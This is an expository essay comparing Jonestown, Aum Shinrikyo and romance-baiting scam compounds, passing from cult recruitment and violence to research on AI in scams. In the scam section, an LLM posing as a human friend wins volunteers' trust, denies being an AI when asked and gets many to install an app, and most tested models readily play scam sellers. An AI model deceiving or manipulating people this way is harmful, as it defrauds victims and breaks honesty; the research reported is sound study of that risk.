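Leo Ryan, a congressman from California, reached Jonestown on 17 November with a group of journalists and four relatives of members to find out whether the Temple was holding Americans against their will. That evening, residents stood and applauded for a long time when he said that some of them thought Jonestown was the best thing that had ever happened to them. But two people secretly asked for help to leave, and by the next afternoon about 15 had decided to go with him. Gunmen from Jonestown followed the party to the airstrip and killed Ryan, three journalists and Patricia Parks, one of the departing members.

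At Jonestown, Jones told the residents that attackers were coming to torture their children, and that everyone should die first. Adults gave cyanide to the children before taking it themselves, willingly or not. At the Temple's house in Georgetown, Guyana's capital, Sharon Amos received the order by radio and killed her three children and herself. Other members in the city did not follow her example.

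The official toll is 918 dead, with 909 at Jonestown, five at the airstrip and four in Georgetown. The San Diego archive has named 916 of them. Of the 912 who belonged to the Temple or lived at Jonestown, 379 were aged 20 or under and 186 were over 60.

People still disagree about whether to call this suicide. The word is plainly wrong for the children. Some elderly people died in their beds, and Moore counts them among the murdered too. Alternative Considerations' *Jonestown As a Reflection of American Society* concludes that nobody can know how many of the other adults were willing. The religion historian David Chidester argued that many, perhaps most, of them saw their deaths as a redemptive act. Residents had written to Jones that they were ready to die for the cause, and one mother promised to "take care of" her children if the need arose.

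Those letters are weak evidence of what people wanted. For years, members had signed whatever the Temple expected them to, and going along with several rehearsals showed obedience rather than a wish to die. The children died first, and parents who had just watched this may have had no wish to live. Some security guards carried guns. "Mass murder and suicide" is therefore more accurate than "mass suicide", though nobody can say how many of the deaths were murders and how many were suicides.

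A few people resisted. On a tape of the final meeting, Christine Miller asks whether it is too late to move to the Soviet Union, as Jones had promised, and suggests an airlift. According to Alternative Considerations' *How many people survived November 18?*, three men independently decided not to take part and survived. Hyacinth Thrash slept through the deaths. Eleven others had walked out that morning, pretending to go on a picnic. Together with those who left with Ryan, about 30 people got away by choice, roughly 3% of those who woke up at Jonestown that day. Many more may have wanted to leave, but anyone who wanted to go with Ryan had to ask in front of Jones.

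### Dependence on Jones

Jones gave orders on matters large and small, and his closest aides owed their positions to him. By 1978 he was addicted to prescription drugs and his mind was deteriorating. He would not go to Georgetown for medical treatment because he feared arrest over the custody of John Stoen. No one at Jonestown had the power to remove him, as a church board that could dismiss its pastor might have done.

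Moore thinks the settlement could have survived if Jones had died or a group of leaders had deposed him. She points out that the first settlers worked for three years without his supervision. But they were self-disciplined volunteers supported by money from California, and they numbered only about 40 at the start of 1977. A community of a thousand, nearly half of them children or elderly people without regular jobs, would have been much harder to keep going. It would have had a better chance if new leaders had spent the money held in the foreign accounts.

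The Temple held off its critics for several years. In 1972 it picketed the San Francisco Examiner and threatened to sue, and the paper dropped the second half of an eight-part series. Eight young members left in 1973 without telling their parents because they thought their parents would try to stop them. While New West was preparing its article on the Temple in 1977, its two offices each received as many as 50 calls and 70 letters a day. The magazine published the article anyway, and Jones left for Guyana shortly before it appeared. Hundreds of members followed him, so the Temple lost most of the volunteers who had made it useful to San Francisco politicians.

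Former members and relatives then formed a group called the Concerned Relatives, which lobbied Congress, filed lawsuits and alerted the press. Deborah Layton Blakey, a financial secretary who escaped in May 1978, publicly described the suicide rehearsals the following month. Moore blames the disaster partly on this pressure, which confirmed residents' belief that enemies would never leave them alone, and she regards Ryan's visit as the spark. This may well explain the timing but not the origin of the plan, since Jones's inner circle had discussed mass suicide four years before the relatives organised. The House committee's staff also estimated that the deaths began at about 5 p.m., about twenty minutes before the first shots at the airstrip.

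## Aum Shinrikyo

In 1984 Chizuo Matsumoto, a partly blind acupuncturist with a conviction for selling fake medicine, began teaching yoga to about 15 people in Tokyo. Eleven years later his followers released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway during the morning rush hour, killing 14 people. By then he called himself Shoko Asahara, and his movement, Aum Shinrikyo ("Aum Supreme Truth"), had over 10,000 members in Japan. Unlike Peoples Temple, which killed mostly its own members, Aum attacked strangers. It had trained scientists and a great deal of money to carry out its attacks.

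### From a yoga class to a movement

Asahara first reached people through print. In 1985 an occult magazine published a photograph of him apparently levitating, and from 1986 he promised in his books that readers could develop supernatural powers by following his exercises. Some readers came to the group's classes, and members also brought in people they knew. Ikuo Hayashi, a heart surgeon, joined and later gave up his career to live in the group with his wife and children.

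Kenichi Hirose, a graduate student in physics, recalled buying one of Aum's books in 1988 and, about a week later, feeling the bodily sensations it described. He joined soon afterwards as a lay member. He seems to have believed before he had a friend in the group, while Lofland and Stark found the opposite order in the early Unification Church. But he had spent a year among other believers before he took the larger step of giving up his career, turning down a job at a large electronics company.

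Lay members lived at home, kept their jobs and paid for courses and initiations, some costing as much as ¥1 million. From 1986 the most committed could become renunciants. They gave their savings and property to Aum, cut off contact with their families and moved into communal buildings, where they worked without pay and slept little. A renunciant who changed his mind had no home or money to go back to, and leaving could be dangerous. In February 1989 members killed Shuji Taguchi, a renunciant who wanted to leave. That November six members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer acting for renunciants' parents, along with his wife and baby son.

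Several of Asahara's senior followers had trained in science or engineering. Hideo Murai had studied astrophysics, Masami Tsuchiya chemistry and Seiichi Endo virology, while Fumihiro Joyu, the group's spokesman, had a master's degree in artificial intelligence. Asahara presented enlightenment as a series of stages that people could check against their own experience, which may have appealed to students used to experiments. Long breathing exercises and lack of sleep produce strong sensations, which followers mistook for proof of everything else he taught. Aum also gave people in their twenties and thirties laboratories, budgets and titles that they would have waited decades for elsewhere.

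These graduates stand out because they ran the group and committed its worst crimes, but they were a small part of the membership. Showing that science graduates were especially likely to join would require comparing their share of Aum's members with their share of Japanese people of the same age. Nobody recorded how many readers and yoga students lost interest, so there is no conversion rate for Aum either.

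### Members in Japan and Russia

Aum had about 11,400 members in Japan in March 1995, according to the usual official figure, and 1,400 of them were renunciants. It had grown from 15 people in eleven years, an average of about 83% a year, which is faster than the Latter-day Saints grew in their first decade. But 10,000 members were lay people, some of whom had probably done little more than pay for a course. The number of renunciants, about 12% of the total, is a better measure of how many people Aum could direct from day to day.

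Claims about Aum's following in Russia are much less reliable. Asahara toured the country in 1992, and Aum bought time on a national radio station and opened centres in Moscow. Estimates of 30,000 or more Russian followers circulated widely, and US Senate investigators repeated one in 1995. No membership list supports these numbers, which seem to include many people who only attended free classes or meetings. Most of those counted were probably what Stark and Bainbridge call an audience or clients. A Moscow court banned the group's activities in 1995. The Japanese government's report to parliament for 2024 says that Aum's successors still have members in Russia but gives no number.

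### The 1990 election

In February 1990 Asahara and 24 followers stood for the lower house of Japan's parliament. Supporters danced in the street in papier-mâché masks of his face and sang a song about him. All 25 candidates lost by wide margins. Asahara received 1,783 votes, some of which must have come from his own members. The winners in his Tokyo district each received tens of thousands. Asahara told his followers that the authorities had rigged the count.

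Voting for Asahara required far less commitment than giving up a career to join Aum, yet hardly anyone did it. Aum had done well with people who had picked up a book on supernatural powers or come to a yoga class, but the election put its message in front of the general public. The result also reflects the group's reputation. A weekly magazine had run a series of articles attacking Aum in late 1989, and many people suspected Aum of taking the Sakamoto family after they disappeared. An unknown group with the same teachings might have done somewhat better, though surely not well enough to win a seat.

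Aum members had already killed Taguchi and the Sakamotos before the defeat, so it can't have been the event that turned the group violent, though some accounts treat it that way. It may have changed the scale of what Asahara planned, since the group's first attempts at biological attacks came within months.

### What the money and staff produced

Aum's income came from fees, gifts, renunciants' property and businesses that paid their staff almost nothing. It ran computer shops, restaurants, a publishing house and a hospital. It also profited from a land dispute. In 1990 Aum bought land in Namino, a village in southern Japan, for about ¥50 million. Residents fought the settlement for years, and in 1994 the village paid Aum ¥920 million to leave, about 18 times the purchase price.

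Press reports and the Senate investigators put Aum's wealth at around $1 billion. After a court declared the group bankrupt in 1996, the trustee eventually paid victims about ¥1.5 billion (roughly $14 million), or about 40% of their ¥3.8 billion in claims. This was less than 2% of the reported wealth. Aum had spent heavily and probably hid some of its assets, and few buyers wanted its buildings. Even so, the $1 billion figure was an estimate, and the trustee never found assets close to that amount.

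| Project | What Aum committed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Election, 1990 | 25 candidates | No seats |
| Biological weapons, 1990–95 | Laboratories, staff and repeated attempts at attacks | No known deaths |
| Nuclear weapons, from 1993 | A remote sheep station in Australia, where members looked for uranium | No weapon |
| Assault rifles, 1994–95 | A factory intended to make 1,000 | One finished rifle |
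| Chemical weapons, 1993–95 | About $30 million, by a common estimate | 22 deaths in two mass attacks, and at least one other murder |

Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls Aum's biological weapons programme the most extensive that any non-state group is known to have run. It lasted about five years, and there is no evidence that it killed anyone. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* (Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith, 2016) examines the group's nuclear and chemical projects as complex engineering efforts, of which only the chemical one produced a weapon.

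On 27 June 1994, Aum members released sarin in Matsumoto, a city in central Japan, near the homes of three judges who were due to rule in a land dispute involving the group. The judges survived, but the attack injured about 600 people and killed eight, one of whom died in 2008 after years in a coma.

On 20 March 1995 members released sarin on three subway lines in Tokyo to disrupt a police investigation. NHK World's *Survey* (2026) gives the toll as 14 dead and about 6,300 injured. Other counts of the injured are as low as 1,000, largely because thousands of people who went to hospital that day had slight symptoms or none. A victims' support group sent questionnaires to 1,058 survivors and relatives in late 2025, and 26.1% of the survivors who replied had symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder. Only 323 people replied in all, so the rate among all survivors could be higher or lower.

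In 2004 a court sentenced Asahara to death for crimes that had killed 27 people by the time prosecutors charged him. Nineteen died in the two sarin attacks. The other eight, including Taguchi and the Sakamoto family, died in individual killings, nearly all of which required no scientific skill. Japan executed Asahara and 12 of his followers in July 2018.

### Why results fell short of resources

The fullest explanation is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, led the project, and his team interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the group, some of them on death row. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* points out that earlier writers had paid far less attention to the group's failed biological weapons programme than to its chemical attacks.

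Secrecy kept most of the group's members out of the weapons work. The scientists could not ask outside specialists for advice, and most renunciants did not know that a few of their colleagues were working on weapons. Courts convicted about 190 members for all crimes combined, fewer than 2% of the Japanese membership in 1995. The thousands of other members funded the weapons programmes by giving money and running shops, but did not help solve technical problems.

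Asahara chose people for their loyalty. Endo had trained as a virologist but never finished his doctorate, and he stayed in charge of the biological work through years of failure because he held a high spiritual rank and Asahara trusted him. In 1994 the group reorganised as a shadow government with its own ministries. Kiyohide Hayakawa, who had studied agriculture and helped murder the Sakamotos, became minister of construction.

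The work was also rushed. Asahara based the deadlines on his prophecies of war, and he ordered production on a huge scale before anyone had shown that the process worked on a small one. When a project stalled, he often moved on to another. The scientists had little time to find out what had gone wrong, and little reason to tell him if they did. A disciple who reported that Asahara's plan had failed was admitting weak faith, and even risked being suspected of spying. Yuki and colleagues found that accidents kept happening but did not stop the work.

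They also found that the hierarchy had advantages. A leader who answers to nobody can quickly start an expensive and criminal project, and Asahara's inner circle showed little resistance when he turned to mass murder. But the obedience that helped start the programmes also made them hard to correct.

Men sentenced to death have reasons to play down their own part or blame a dead colleague, and the researchers were asking about events from about fifteen years earlier. Some secret government laboratories have succeeded even though they also worked in haste and under loyal managers. Aum's organisation is a plausible explanation for its failures, but a single case can't show how much each fault contributed, or whether a better-run group with the same people would have overcome the technical difficulties.

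### How close Aum came to something worse

Bleek concludes that repeated failures did not deter Aum, and Yuki and colleagues judged its chemical programme more capable than the subway attack would suggest. On 1 January 1995 a newspaper reported that police had found chemical traces of sarin close to Aum's main settlement, near Mount Fuji. Asahara feared a raid and had his followers destroy their stock. When he ordered the subway attack in March, they had about two days to prepare and used a smaller, weaker supply. Without the newspaper report, many more people might have died.

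The police had missed earlier chances. An Aum badge lay on the floor of the Sakamotos' flat, but officers treated the family as missing persons. A member who had taken part in the murders left Aum in February 1990 and anonymously sent police a map of where the killers had buried the baby. Police searched, found nothing, and did not recover the bodies until September 1995. In 1993 residents near one of Aum's Tokyo buildings complained of a foul smell, which came from an attempted biological attack. Aum refused to let officials in, and the officials did not pursue the matter. After the Matsumoto attack, the main suspect was Yoshiyuki Kono, a local man who had called the ambulance and whose wife the attack had left in a coma.

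Police were slow to act against Aum partly because Tokyo had registered it as a religious corporation in August 1989, and they were wary of seeming to persecute a religion. Each prefecture also had its own police force, so officers in one knew little about what those in another had found.

Although police pressure was late and unfocused, it damaged Aum, because fear of a raid made the group destroy in days what had taken it more than a year to make. The pessimistic reading is strongest for the chemical programme, which had killed people in Matsumoto and was growing when the newspaper report interrupted it. It is weaker for the biological programme. Aum worked on that for five years with almost no interference and showed little sign of learning from its mistakes, so more time alone might not have helped. But Aum needed only one attempt to succeed, and nobody could safely have assumed its leaders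 would stay incompetent.

### The successor groups

Aum's remnants renamed themselves Aleph in 2000. Joyu left in 2007 to found Hikari no Wa ("Circle of Light"), which says it has rejected Asahara. Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency believes the group is only hiding its devotion to him. In 2015 a third group, which officials call "Yamada and others", split from Aleph in a dispute over how to run it. The agency monitors all three groups.

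| Date | Members in Japan | Renunciants |
|---|---|---|
| March 1995 | 11,400 | 1,400 |
| December 2024 | 1,650 | 250 |
| January 2025 | 1,600 | – |

The last two rows come from different official documents and are both rounded, so membership may not have fallen by a full 50 people in a month. Over thirty years it fell by about 86%. The number of renunciants fell slightly less than the number of lay members, and the agency reports that many of those who remain joined before the sarin attacks. They have stayed through the trials, the executions and decades of public hatred. Some certainly still believe, but a person who gave away everything at 25 and is now nearly 60 would also find it very hard to start again.

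All these figures are estimates. In September 2026 the Public Security Examination Commission, which rules on the agency's requests, found that Aleph had failed to report lay members, members under 20, eight businesses and at least ten bank accounts. The agency also has an interest in presenting the groups as a continuing threat, because monitoring them is one of its main jobs.

Aleph has recruited much as Aum did. According to the government's report to parliament, Aleph contacted young people through social media and invited them to yoga classes and study groups that hid its name. The Japan Times reported in March 2025 that Aleph also used conspiracy theories, and that Aum's successor groups were still gaining young members. Hiding its name is even more useful to Aleph than to the Unification Church, because nearly every adult in Japan knows what Aum did.

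Since March 2023 the commission has repeatedly barred Aleph from using some of its buildings and from accepting gifts. The latest order covers 15 sites for six months from 21 September 2026. Aleph responded by telling lay members to practise at home and by streaming events to them, some from inside vehicles. The agency says that organised recruitment has still stagnated and that more members have left. The agency has an incentive to credit its own orders, but if it is right, online teaching has been a poor substitute for places where recruits and members can meet.

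Aleph still owes compensation to Aum's victims. In November 2020 the Supreme Court upheld a judgment ordering it to pay the remaining amount, about ¥1 billion. The Yomiuri Shimbun's *Aleph, Aum Supreme Truth Cult’s Successor, Fails to Report ¥700 Million* (2025) reports an agency's finding that companies linked to Aleph held about ¥700 million in undeclared assets, apparently to keep them from the victims. The agency says that Asahara's second son secretly leads the group and decided to withhold the information. In Jiji Press' *Ex-Aum Leader’s 2nd Son Seeks Damages from Govt* (2026), he denies this, saying that he has never belonged to Aleph and does not believe in Aum. He is suing the government over an attempt to inspect his home.

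Surveillance of the three groups began in 2000, and the commission has renewed it eight times. The current term ends on 31 January 2027, and the agency asked for a ninth renewal on 2 November 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *公安調査庁、オウム真理教の観察処分の更新を請求 9回目 報告事項に金品受け取りの仕組みを追加* (2026). Its officers had carried out 106 inspections since the last renewal. The agency also wants the groups to report how they collect money.

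### Aum and Peoples Temple

Aum's renunciants and the Peoples Temple members at Jonestown were about equally devoted. Both gave up their property, lived where their leader told them to and in some cases killed on his orders. The Temple's experienced campaigners worked for other people's candidates, while Aum ran its own and lost every race. Aum had chemists, engineers and more profitable businesses. Asahara sought an armed conflict with the Japanese state, while Jones wanted to take his followers out of the American government's reach. But the Temple, which had no scientists, killed more than 900 people in a day, over thirty times as many as Aum killed in six years. Jones's victims lived in a settlement he controlled, hours from any help, and many were children. Aum's victims were strangers in a city with many hospitals, and most of the people it attacked survived.

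## Romance-baiting scams and the test of an AI operator

In a romance-baiting scam, someone befriends or courts a stranger online for weeks or months, then persuades them to put money into a fake investment, usually in cryptocurrency. The scam is commonly called "pig butchering", but many researchers avoid the term because it demeans the victims. Many of the people who run these scams do so because guards will not let them leave, whereas Aum's renunciants worked long hours because they believed in Asahara. Nearly all the work is typing messages, so an LLM could take it over more easily than it could a missionary's visits or a weekend at Boonville.

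### Contact, trust and extraction

For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders and five victims between 2022 and 2025. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level workers, most of them survivors of human trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers divide the scam into three stages, which they call hook, line and sinker.

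Workers first message large numbers of strangers, often from a fake dating profile or by pretending to have the wrong number. In the first few conversations, they find out the target's age, job, family situation, daily schedule and investing experience. The team then decides whether to continue. Workers move promising targets to a private messaging app, supposedly for privacy, so the original platform can no longer monitor the conversation.

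The worker builds trust by sending frequent, personal messages until the conversation is part of the target's day. The invented character is usually attractive, rich and self-made, and mentions investing only gradually. One survivor played a successful woman in her 30s who worked in the beauty industry. The bosses chose that job because most men would not ask much about it, and because a woman with her own income would not seem to be after their money.

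The scammers first persuade the target to make a small deposit on a trading platform they control. The platform shows impressive gains, and the target can often withdraw some real money. The scammers then ask for larger and more urgent investments. When the target tries to take the money out, they invent fees, freeze the account or claim "system errors", and they keep demanding more until the target runs out of money or gives up.

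Romance-baiting scams escalate a victim's financial commitment. One victim had long refused to invest and told the scammer that it was risky. The scammer praised the victim's caution, apologised for any discomfort, and suggested that the victim help manage his account instead. He later talked about moving to the same city and building a life together.

### Staffing and triage

In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, roughly 260 (87%) made contact with targets and built trust. The other 40 or so handled extraction, management, money laundering and technology. Gressel and colleagues worked this out from insiders' accounts, floor plans drawn by trafficking survivors, and numbers confirmed by personnel staff. Other divisions may divide their staff differently, but 127 of the 145 insiders described a systematic transfer of targets from one group of workers to another.

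Most of the work is building trust, so workers try to avoid people who will never pay. They look for people with money and for signs that someone may be easy to manipulate, such as loneliness or quick, eager replies. They drop people who have little to invest, answer rarely, keep expressing doubts or show no warmth. Many failures therefore happen partly because workers chose to give up, so they don't show how hard those people would have been to persuade.

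Scripts and training let a scam compound replace workers quickly. New arrivals learn how to answer objections and keep a character consistent. One Malaysian survivor remembered lessons on personality types and giving the target "emotional value". When a relationship seemed stable, workers passed the account to another team. One worker reported not knowing how that team took the money.

### Captive workers

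Duncan Okindo, a 26-year-old Kenyan who was supporting his family, accepted what he thought was a customer service job in Bangkok. He says kidnappers took him from the airport across the border to KK Park, a guarded compound in Myanmar, where he spent four months (Insurance Journal, *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’*, 2025). *Inside the compounds of Asia’s $10 billion scam industry* (Wu, 2025) describes trafficked staff who slept at work and spent 16 hours a day sending messages.

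Compounds make leaving expensive and dangerous, and these exit costs do not depend on what the worker believes. Gressel and colleagues heard of threats of violence for missed quotas and of inflated charges that kept workers in debt, including one for "breathing seaside air". One family paid $40,000 to get a relative out of Myanmar. When another worker asked to stop scamming, the team leader demanded repayment of what the company had spent on bringing that worker to Cambodia.

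Survivors' accounts could be unrepresentative, since the researchers found many of their interviewees through charities and survivors' networks. But some evidence comes from the operators themselves. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) reports that users in a Cambodian network used ChatGPT to help record workers' debts, wage deductions and fines. Some conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts. Some workers take the job willingly, though, and in one compound supervisors could come and go as they liked.

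*Inside a huge compound on Thailand-Cambodia border* (Wu, 2026) describes a visit to a scam site that covered about 197 acres and had held some 10,000 workers. Gressel and colleagues identified more than 500 suspected sites in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines. Scam centres elsewhere are often much smaller, and *A World of Deceit* (Amerhauser and Goodwin, 2026) describes some in prisons, apartments and ordinary offices.

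### Losses, replies and payments

The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimates that scams cost victims between $88.3 billion and $114.1 billion in 2025, according to the Associated Press' *International criminal groups use technology to expand in and beyond Asia* (2026). The figure covers East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand, and includes many kinds of online scam. ChinaTechNews' *Asian Online Scam Victims Lost Upto $114 Billion In 2025* (2026) says this is at least three times the 2023 estimate of $18 billion to $37 billion. The increase was probably that large, but the lowest figure for 2025 is only 2.4 times the highest for 2023.

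American figures come from complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The AI-related complaint counts and losses below are from Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026). The other complaint counts are from IC3 (2026), and the other losses are also from IC3.

| Category, 2025 | Complaints | Reported losses | Average loss |
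|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.6 billion | $118,000 |
| Confidence and romance fraud | 23,159 | $929 million | $40,000 |
| AI-related complaints | 22,364 | $893 million | $40,000 |

The FBI's fraud figures have no separate category for romance-baiting. A man who lost his savings on a fake girlfriend's trading platform might be counted under investment fraud or romance fraud. The closest match is probably investment fraud involving cryptocurrency, which cost Americans $7.2 billion, according to Gizmodo's *Crypto Investment Scams Were the Most Costly Type of Fraud* (2026). That total includes some victims who had no relationship with the scammer and leaves out many who did but never complained to the FBI. A few very large losses also raise the averages, and people who lose a lot may be more likely to report it.

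None of these sources counts the people who ignored a message or stopped replying. The best clue comes from records smuggled out by Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man whom traffickers took to a scam centre in Myanmar, where he posed as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman called Ella. The records show that he targeted about 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in one month, according to the Associated Press' *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026). On a typical shift he chatted with more than 100 people, under orders to make each fall in love within four days.

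Targeting 50,000 people a month means contacting one every 35 seconds for 16 hours a day, so most can have received little more than an opening message. If he had chatted with 100 new people on each of 30 shifts, he would have talked to 3,000, or 6% of those he targeted. The true share was probably lower, because winning someone's affection in four days meant talking to them on several shifts. His records don't show how many people paid.

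Very few targets would need to fall for the scam. One victim losing $118,000, the FBI's average for investment fraud, would mean a success rate of 0.002% of the people targeted. That is one-fiftieth of the rate Latter-day Saint missionaries achieved by knocking on strangers' doors.

Messages that scammers pasted into ChatGPT also show that many attempts failed. In OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025), a report on an earlier Cambodian network, some targets told the scammer to leave them alone or said that it was a scam. Some of the network's social media posts got no response. Other conversations mentioned transactions worth thousands of dollars, though OpenAI could not see whether anyone had paid.

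### Seven days with a human and an LLM

Gressel and colleagues then tested whether an LLM could carry out the trust stage. They recruited 36 volunteers from a university community and its networks. Four took part in a pilot, and ten of the remaining 32 withdrew. The 22 who finished were 14 women and eight men from 12 countries, and most had a university degree.

The researchers told the volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer texted two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. The volunteers did not know that one partner was an LLM. The other was a member of the university who had received six hours of training and chatted with them as part of their normal work.

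The LLM partner ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with OpenAI's GPT-4o for summaries and as a backup. Other software paced the replies and kept a record of earlier days. Depending on the volunteer's sex, the LLM played a 31-year-old software engineer from Mumbai or a 33-year-old social media consultant from Delhi. The human partners played similar characters.

Both partners followed a week-long plan that drew on scammers' playbooks, but the researchers allowed friendship and not romance. The LLM's conversations started with subjects such as food, hobbies and childhood. On the fourth day its character had a mild fever, which invited sympathy. On the fifth day the character mentioned helping a friend improve an app, and on the seventh it asked the volunteer to install the app. The human partner also ended the week by recommending a harmless app.

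The volunteers then rated both partners on several trust scales. In the table, the p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if volunteers trusted the two kinds of partner equally.

| Measure | LLM compared with human | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional trust | Higher | 0.004 |
| Overall trust | Higher | 0.007 |
| Feeling of connection | Higher | 0.020 |
| Reliability | Higher, but could be chance | 0.076 |
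| Trust in online conversation | Higher, but could be chance | 0.085 |

About ten of the 22 volunteers (46%) installed the LLM's app, and about four (18%) installed the human's. Volunteers sent the LLM between 70% and 80% of their messages. One said the conversations were "almost addictive", and another felt heard and understood.

A few volunteers wondered during the week whether the partner was an AI. One asked, and accepted the partner's reply that he was typing between work projects. The LLM once forgot a volunteer's name, but the volunteer accepted its apology for being forgetful. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI and asked which, 20 of the 22 chose correctly. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. The volunteers may also have noticed something odd earlier and seen no reason to act on it. Unlike a scam target, they had a human partner to compare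 the LLM with.

### How much the experiment shows

One strength of the comparison is that every volunteer talked to both kinds of partner, so the LLM can't have scored higher just because it happened to get the more trusting people.

The installation figures are weaker evidence than the trust scores because the gap comes from about six people. The strength of that evidence also depends on how many people installed both apps, but the paper gives only the two percentages. Chance would produce a gap this lopsided about 3% of the time if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the LLM's, and about 18% of the time if nobody installed both.

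The ten withdrawals could also affect the results. Volunteers gave lack of time or interest as their reasons, and someone bored by both partners would probably have installed neither app. Counting all ten as refusals would lower the rates to 31% of everyone who started for the LLM and 13% for the human.

The human and the LLM also made different requests. The human recommended a puzzle game, while the LLM recommended a productivity app that its character had supposedly helped to improve. Many people with no interest in a puzzle game would install an app as a favour to a friend who had worked on it. To separate the effect of the persuader from that of the request, each kind of partner should have recommended each app to half the volunteers.

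The human partners may also have been easy for the LLM to beat, because they had six hours' training and other work to do. Gressel and colleagues think real scammers would perform better because they have months of practice and desperate reasons to succeed. That is plausible, but a captive worker in the middle of a 16-hour shift, with 100 other conversations open, may listen less well than a university employee. So we can't tell from the experiment whether an LLM would outdo the workers it might replace.

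The setting made trust unusually easy for both partners. They introduced themselves as part of the study team, so volunteers had a university's assurance that they were safe to talk to. Volunteers risked no money, received a small payment, and had agreed to talk every day, whereas someone who gets an unexpected message from a stranger can ignore it. The experiment did not cover the contact stage, where most targets drop out, and a week is too short to show whether an LLM could keep up a relationship for months.

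On the other hand, a scam worker doesn't always need months to win enough trust for a handover, and Koorimannil had four days to do it. The results are reasonable evidence that an LLM of early 2025 could keep up a friendship by text for a week and earn at least as much trust as briefly trained people did, but poor evidence of how many people would give a scammer their savings.

### AI use inside the compounds

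From late 2024 Gressel and colleagues also asked insiders about AI, and all 34 people they interviewed in this period reported daily use of ChatGPT. The usual tasks were translating messages, improving their tone and drafting replies based on the chat so far. Scammers also routinely used face-swapping software for short video calls. One worker who spoke no English said the translations could convey different emotions.

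Automation was much less common. Fewer than 35% of insiders described practices such as generating varied opening messages or using an LLM to keep several conversations going at once. In some operations, bots sent the greetings and people took over when a target replied. No insider reported an LLM running the whole trust stage or a complete scam.

The main obstacle was cost, since insiders said trafficked workers were still cheaper than using an LLM for the conversations. That could change quickly, because a compound has to feed, house and guard its workers and buy protection from local officials, and police can raid it. Insiders also wanted experienced people to handle the money, because one mistake at that point could waste weeks of work. Gressel and colleagues predict that the first two stages will become fully automatic as LLMs get cheaper, but the syndicates already have a workforce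 that makes them a great deal of money.

Model refusals may not be much of an obstacle to scammers. Gressel and colleagues found that existing safeguards did little to prevent or detect this misuse, because most of the conversation looks like ordinary friendliness. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) reports that, when asked, eight of ten models played the seller in a simple marketplace scam in almost every conversation.

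*Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026), a report by the non-profit C4ADS, describes two sets of more specialised software that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines had used. Together, the products translated over 100 languages, generated automatic replies and helped workers pass a target to a colleague. One also analysed workers' behaviour for their bosses, so AI was helping to control the captives as well as deceive the targets. The description of these features is based partly on the sellers' advertising and code, which can't show how often workers used each one. Buyers of such tools took in tens of millions of dollars, according to an analysis for the Associated Press, but they might have made much of that money without the tools.

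OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the closest thing to an automated operation. A network that very likely worked from Cambodia advertised a fake dating service to Indonesian men. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist talked to the men who clicked the advertisements, then sent them to a messaging app. There, automated software and human workers using ChatGPT both took part in the conversation. Once a man seemed to trust the receptionist, a "mentor" took over and pressed him to pay for a series of tasks. The scammers' messages suggest that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify either figure.

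This goes further than most of what the insiders described, but people still worked on building trust and collecting the money. The network OpenAI reported on in July 2026 was more conventional and used ChatGPT mainly to create characters, write and translate messages, and do office work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had already reported that criminals were adding AI to existing ways of working rather than designing new ones around it. OpenAI can see only what passes through its own services, so it could miss an operation that runs its own model.

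*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (2026) reports similar findings from cybercrime forums. Some users were trying to use AI to talk to more romance-scam victims at once, but they often still relied on packs of ready-made messages and pictures. These frauds were heavily automated long before LLMs existed. Forum users may not be typical of the syndicates, which have far more money and their own software teams.

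The FBI's count of AI-related complaints doesn't show how much difference AI has made. The $893 million in losses is about 5% of the $17.7 billion that Americans lost to online fraud in 2025. But a victim can report AI only if she suspects it, and someone who has spent a month talking to "Ella" can't tell whether a worker or a machine translated the messages.

Translation is the best-documented change. The syndicates at first targeted mainly Chinese speakers, but Koorimannil's targets included a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan and a port officer in Argentina. AI has let one worker reach many more people, but the syndicates evidently still want workers. The Cambodian network that OpenAI exposed in July was using ChatGPT to advertise for "chatters", with flights and meals included. The Associated Press reports that satellite images show at least 25 new compounds in Myanmar since a crackdown in the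 autumn of 2025.

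## Who joins: circumstances or personality

Scam workers drop targets who reply coolly and keep those who seem lonely and eager, so they evidently think some people are much easier to win over. Researchers have argued for decades about whether some people are also much easier to recruit into high-demand groups, and if so, why.

One explanation for why people join cults is personality. Barker's 1986 review describes opponents of cults who believed that joiners were abnormally weak or pathetic, and some clinicians have looked for a disorder or an unhappy childhood to explain the decision. The other explanation is that joiners are ordinary people who were invited at the right moment. Chris Edwards had just finished university and lost his girlfriend when a stranger in Berkeley asked him to dinner. A year earlier, coursework or a relationship might have kept him from going.

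Lists of risk factors for joining a cult often mix personality traits with circumstances. The list in Psychiatric Times' *Clinical Update Cults* includes gullibility and unassertiveness, which are fairly lasting traits, along with high stress, which can pass in a few months. If traits matter most, a good questionnaire should find the people at risk, because they stay at risk all their lives. But if a great many people are each at risk for a short time because of their circumstances, their answers from a year ago are of little use.

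### Barker's comparison groups

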